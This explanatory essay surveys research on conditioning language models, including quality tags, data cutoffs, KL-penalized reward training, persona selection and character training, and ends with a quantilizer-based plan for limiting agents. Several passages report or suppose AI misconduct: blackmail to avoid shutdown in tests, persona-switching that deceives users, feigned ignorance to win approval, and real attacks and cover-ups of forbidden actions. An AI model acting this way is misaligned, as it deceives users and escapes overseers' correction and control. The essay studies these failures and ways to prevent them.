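Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested labeling training text by quality. They trained small, 124-million-parameter models on 3.32 billion tokens. An automatic classifier scored every sentence for toxicity, meaning rude or abusive language. Sentences that scored low enough got a "good" tag in front of them, and the rest got a "bad" tag. To generate text, the researchers started the model from the good tag. Across 4,096 samples, the average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without tags. Tags for personal information and Python coding style also worked well.

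The tagged models still learned from the bad sentences, because they were trained to predict those sentences after the bad tag. Deleting low-scoring documents also reduced unwanted output, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method in the study. Models first trained with the tags after ordinary pretraining stayed more toxic than models trained with them from the start, even when the later training covered 1.6 billion tokens.

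If a "careful" tag reduced the share of wrong authors by the same factor of 13, a quantilizer could use a q 13 times smaller and keep the same ceiling. But carelessness, unlike rudeness, often isn't visible in a single sentence. The same classifier also assigned the tags and graded the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to write text that a classifier rates well. Any blind spots in the classifier would affect both the tags and the grades.

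In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Tianyu Gao and colleagues came closer to the proposal by putting web addresses in front of documents. They dropped the addresses for the last part of training so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched ordinary pretraining with a third less data. Starting a prompt with Wikipedia's address reduced harmful output, and an invented address that sounded like a quiz site improved answers to general-knowledge questions.

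The invented address is a mixed result for anyone who wants trustworthy labels. Nothing in training linked it to accurate text, so the model presumably responded to the words in it, much as it responds to the words in a prompt. Using meaningless codes as labels would prevent this, but users could then request only labels that the model had seen in training.

### Who would label the careful human?

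Neither experiment labeled text by how carefully its author had acted. A classifier that reads only the text would probably give high scores to text with a careful tone. Labeling plans by their outcomes would give good labels to plans that succeeded by luck, as in Paster and colleagues' gambling example. A better label might be based on records of the work, such as a signed inspection, a completed test or a review by a second engineer. Such records exist for some kinds of work, including software and aircraft maintenance, but they cover a small part of what people write.

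Even a good label is an observation conditional, because it restricts the model to text that a labeler approved, which may not be text by careful people. The gap grows if writers know what the labeler looks for. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a similar condition for images. Instead of putting a picture of a dog in the prompt, the user writes that a second model has detected a dog. This avoids the inconsistencies of an invented picture, but the result depends on how reliable the second model is.

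Users will also want combinations of labels that never occurred in training. For two labels A and B,

P(text | A, B) = P(text, A, B) / P(A, B)

If no training document had both labels, both quantities on the right are zero in the data, so the data don't determine the answer. The model might combine the labels sensibly, or it might follow the more familiar one and ignore the other. A request for a careful human supervising 1,000 software agents could easily be such a combination, because few people have done that job and fewer have written about it. Labels have a practical advantage over free-form prompts, since a developer can count how often each combination occurred and refuse requests for rare ones.

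### Training only on older text

A model trained on labeled text can still imitate unwanted authors, so the user has to select against them. Leaving their text out of training is more thorough. A simple way to exclude most AI-written text is to use only text from 2021 or earlier, because AI systems wrote little of the web before ChatGPT was released in late 2022.

The benefit can be large. In the earlier invented example, evidence against fiction left an able person with 8% of the probability and a non-human or deceptive source with 91%. If the cutoff made the probability of that source negligible, the same evidence would leave the able person with 90% and fiction with 10%. The cutoff only has to make a powerful AI author seem unlikely, not remove all trace of the idea.

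In late 2025, Daniel Göttlich and colleagues announced Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on 80 billion tokens of historical text. The models have much earlier cutoffs, ranging from 1913 to 1946. Their design comes from Qwen3, a family of modern models trained on about 36 trillion tokens, or 450 times as many. A model this small, trained on so little text, can be useful to historians, but it is a poor source of plans for modern equipment. Even a careful engineer in 1913 would know nothing about transistors. The old text also includes writing by novelists, cranks and sellers of patent medicine.

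A cutoff in 2021 would have much smaller drawbacks. The model would lack recent knowledge, but users could supply some of it by putting current manuals and reports in the prompt. The model might treat these documents as fiction, as Gemini 3 did with genuine reports from after its training data ended. This problem may be mild for ordinary engineering, because a manual for a new pump is less surprising than a change in world politics.

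Training on everything and then asking about the past is less reliable. A model trained on text up to 2022 has learned that there was no nuclear war in 2020. Given a report of one, it might respond as if the past had been different, but it might also treat the report as fiction or manipulated evidence. Hubinger and colleagues suggest collecting large datasets now, so that future developers can still train on text from before AI authors became common. They leave open whether such datasets would be big enough for future models.

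### What reward training aims at

Using labels or cutoffs means changing pretraining, which few organizations can afford to repeat. Most developers start from a finished base model and train it with rewards. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the objective of a common version of this training is close to conditioning.

Without a penalty, the best way to maximize the average reward r(x) is to produce only the highest-scoring text x, every time. This is true even if the reward captures exactly what people want, because any probability on another text lowers the average. In practice, models trained this way become repetitive and less fluent. The KL penalty described earlier is meant to prevent this. With it, the trained model π maximizes

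average of r(x) − β × KL(π || π₀)

where π₀ is the base model and β sets the strength of the penalty. To show that the best π is the reweighted base model mentioned earlier, define a target

π\*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x) = β × (log π\*(x) − log π₀(x) + log Z)

Putting this into the objective cancels the terms with π₀ and leaves

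β × log Z − β × KL(π || π\*)

Training can't change the first term. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so the target π\* is the best possible result. This target has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) in place of the likelihood.

The reweighting can also give acceptable texts a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. The target is then exactly the base model conditioned on acceptable text. A quantilizer is one example, where the acceptable texts are those in the top-scoring fraction q.

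A bounded reward gives the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer. If r(x) always lies between 0 and 1, then Z is at least 1, and no text is more than exp(1/β) times as likely under the target as under the base model. This limit is about 7 for β = 0.5, about 150 for β = 0.2, and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. A developer could choose β to match a desired q.

But the limit applies to the target, which training only approximates. Korbak and colleagues note that there may be no setting of the network's parameters that reproduces it exactly. They also say their account doesn't explain why the average reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during training. The reward is also uncertain evidence, because in two studies they cite, the people whose judgments trained it agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time.

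A developer can avoid the approximation by leaving the base model unchanged and sampling until an acceptable answer appears. That answer is drawn from the exact all-or-nothing target. This method takes many more samples per answer than a trained model does, but a quantilizer has to draw many samples anyway.

### Does fine-tuning only select an author?

The mathematics describes ideal training, but Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that real fine-tuned models also behave like conditioned predictors. Marks and colleagues describe a general version, in which each training example is evidence about who is writing, and fine-tuning gives more weight to writers who would have given the trained answer and less to others.

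This view explains some odd results. Researchers trained a model to add security flaws to code in reply to simple programming requests, and in unrelated conversations it began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general, so the training data was evidence of a malicious author. The broad change disappeared when the prompts in the same data openly asked for insecure code, because writing it was then just following instructions. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, described the United States as having 38 states, the number it had in the late nineteenth century.

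In GPT-4o, an internal feature that strongly controlled the broad misbehavior was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a kind of character the model already represented.

Training a model on careful work in a few fields might strengthen its tendency to act as a careful human would in every field, which is encouraging. The worry is that a few examples of skipped checks in the same dataset might strengthen careless behavior just as widely, and nobody would notice from the tasks in the dataset.

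Marks and colleagues think the strict version of the hypothesis is somewhat too strong, partly because of the coin-flip bias described earlier. On one such prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an 88% chance to the outcome that led to a harmless task and 1% to the other. The researchers also gave Claude the start of a recipe for anthrax, with no conversation around it. Claude always changed the subject, whereas a predictor of ordinary documents would sometimes continue the recipe. Other studies have found internal features that exist only after post-training, though in one study they were less than 1% of the total.

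The evidence is mixed on whether post-training also adds new abilities, which conditioning can't do. One study that Marks and colleagues cite found that language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data. In another, small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain new abilities. But reinforcement learning can create skill without any human author to select, since networks that started from random weights have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without seeing any human games.

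Marks and colleagues nevertheless expect today's post-training to produce mostly human-like characters. Pretraining has already taught the model to simulate many people pursuing goals, and further training can adapt one of them more easily than it can build a new kind of agent. They call this the persona selection model. It is weaker than the claim that fine-tuning is conditioning, because it allows training to refine and add to the selected character.

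A model could also learn when to switch characters, which matters for quantilization. In one example, developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a person who lies, or it could learn to play Alice, who knows recent events, on most questions and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. The model as a whole would then deceive the user, even though neither Alice nor Bob ever lies.

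The same thing could happen with plans. Suppose training rewards plans that managers approve quickly, and managers dislike delays for corrosion tests. The model might learn to play an engineer who knows little about corrosion whenever a pipe is old. An honest, fairly careful person could have written any one of these plans, so an inspector reading a single plan would find nothing suspicious. The distribution of plans would still be unsafe, because the model would play the least informed engineer on the jobs where knowledge of corrosion matters most.

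Marks and colleagues expect heavier post-training to make models less like their base models, and think it could eventually produce goals that don't belong to any simulated character. Developers expanded post-training a lot during 2025, but Marks and colleagues had not noticed persona selection becoming a worse guide to model behavior that year. This is their impression from working with the models, and they are unsure what will happen next.

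### Teaching a character

The RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* (2026) uses the term "character training" for post-training that builds traits, values and manner into a model's weights, and describes it as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid 2026. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of one attempt, which aimed to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional tests where, for example, a model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer.

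The researchers blame the misbehavior mainly on gaps in the earlier safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats. When a test gave Claude control of software tools, the model seemed to treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and to continue it the way stories about AI usually go. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a different name. In effect, the name "Claude" had become a label for the trained character, and the training had less influence without it.

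This is a problem for combining the two methods by asking a post-trained assistant to act as a careful engineer called Anna. The new name may lead the model away from the character its developers trained and back toward whatever it learned to associate with Anna in pretraining.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and in which the AI always behaved well. The other rows describe datasets that taught more than the right action:

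| Training data | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|
| None of the following | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar situations | 15% |
| Similar situations, with more reasoning about ethics and values | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 1% |

To get the additional reasoning, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the examples, such as to be open about its uncertainty, and deleted the instructions before training. The AI took the right action in both sets of examples but explained more in the set written with the extra instructions, and that additional explanation accounts for most of the improvement.

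In another dataset, users describe their own ethical dilemmas and the AI advises them. Training on three million tokens of this advice matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The misbehavior rate was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have.

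They also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well, before any chat training. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. The method changes how the model predicts AI characters will behave in general, so it resembles changing the prior in the mixture formula more than writing a better prompt.

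These results suggest training a careful human policy on engineers' explanations of why they stop, as well as on records of them stopping. In the same results, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations like the tests, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training a model on a test of caution could likewise raise its score and hide the fact that it is still careless elsewhere.

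Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less hopeful account from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found particular datasets whose effects spread but saw much narrower effects from more obvious ones.

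*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers some hopeful evidence. AI agents designed post-training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But each of these problems already had public tests that the agents could use to measure progress. No such test exists for whether a model does what careful engineers would do in a situation none of them has faced, so it is hard to know whether training for caution has generalized far enough.

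### A plan for predictors in a world of agents

The leading systems of late 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, are agents post-trained extensively with rewards for completing tasks. The case for conditioning therefore doesn't apply to them without new evidence.

Quantilization works with an agent as the base distribution, but the bound is then relative to the agent, so whether it is acceptable depends on the agent's character. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger judged most models of late 2025 to be pretty well aligned. Hubinger would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what a median human would, though it would be close.

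That is high praise for a model's values, but a quantilizer depends on rare actions. Lindsey mentions recent cases in which Claude and other AIs attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. If such actions help an agent finish its task, they may score well, and selection will make them more common. They may also become harder to spot in advance. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its plans may reveal less about how it reached them.

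A developer could instead let a base model propose the plans and use the agent only to score them. The bound would then be relative to the base model, and because it holds for any score, it would also cover the agent's scoring mistakes. The drawback is that the base model has to produce a good plan at least once in about 1/q draws, and it may almost never do so for long tasks that agents learned through reinforcement learning.

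The two models could also swap roles, so that the agent proposes plans and the base model limits them. Both models assign a probability to any text, so the system could compare the two probabilities for each plan. It could always accept a plan if the agent's probability is at most 1/q times the base model's, accept it only some of the time if the ratio is higher, and pass rejected plans to a human. With the right acceptance rates, the system would accept any given plan at most 1/q times as often as the base model would have written it.

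Differences in wording would make this limit very hard to use for long plans. If the agent's style differs from the base model's by only 0.1 nats per token on average, a 500-token plan differs by 50 nats, a factor of about 5 × 10²¹ in probability. Almost every plan, including the safe ones, would go to the human. The limit would be more practical for short, standard actions such as "close the valve" or "run the test", because two models that agree on what to do have few ways to write it.
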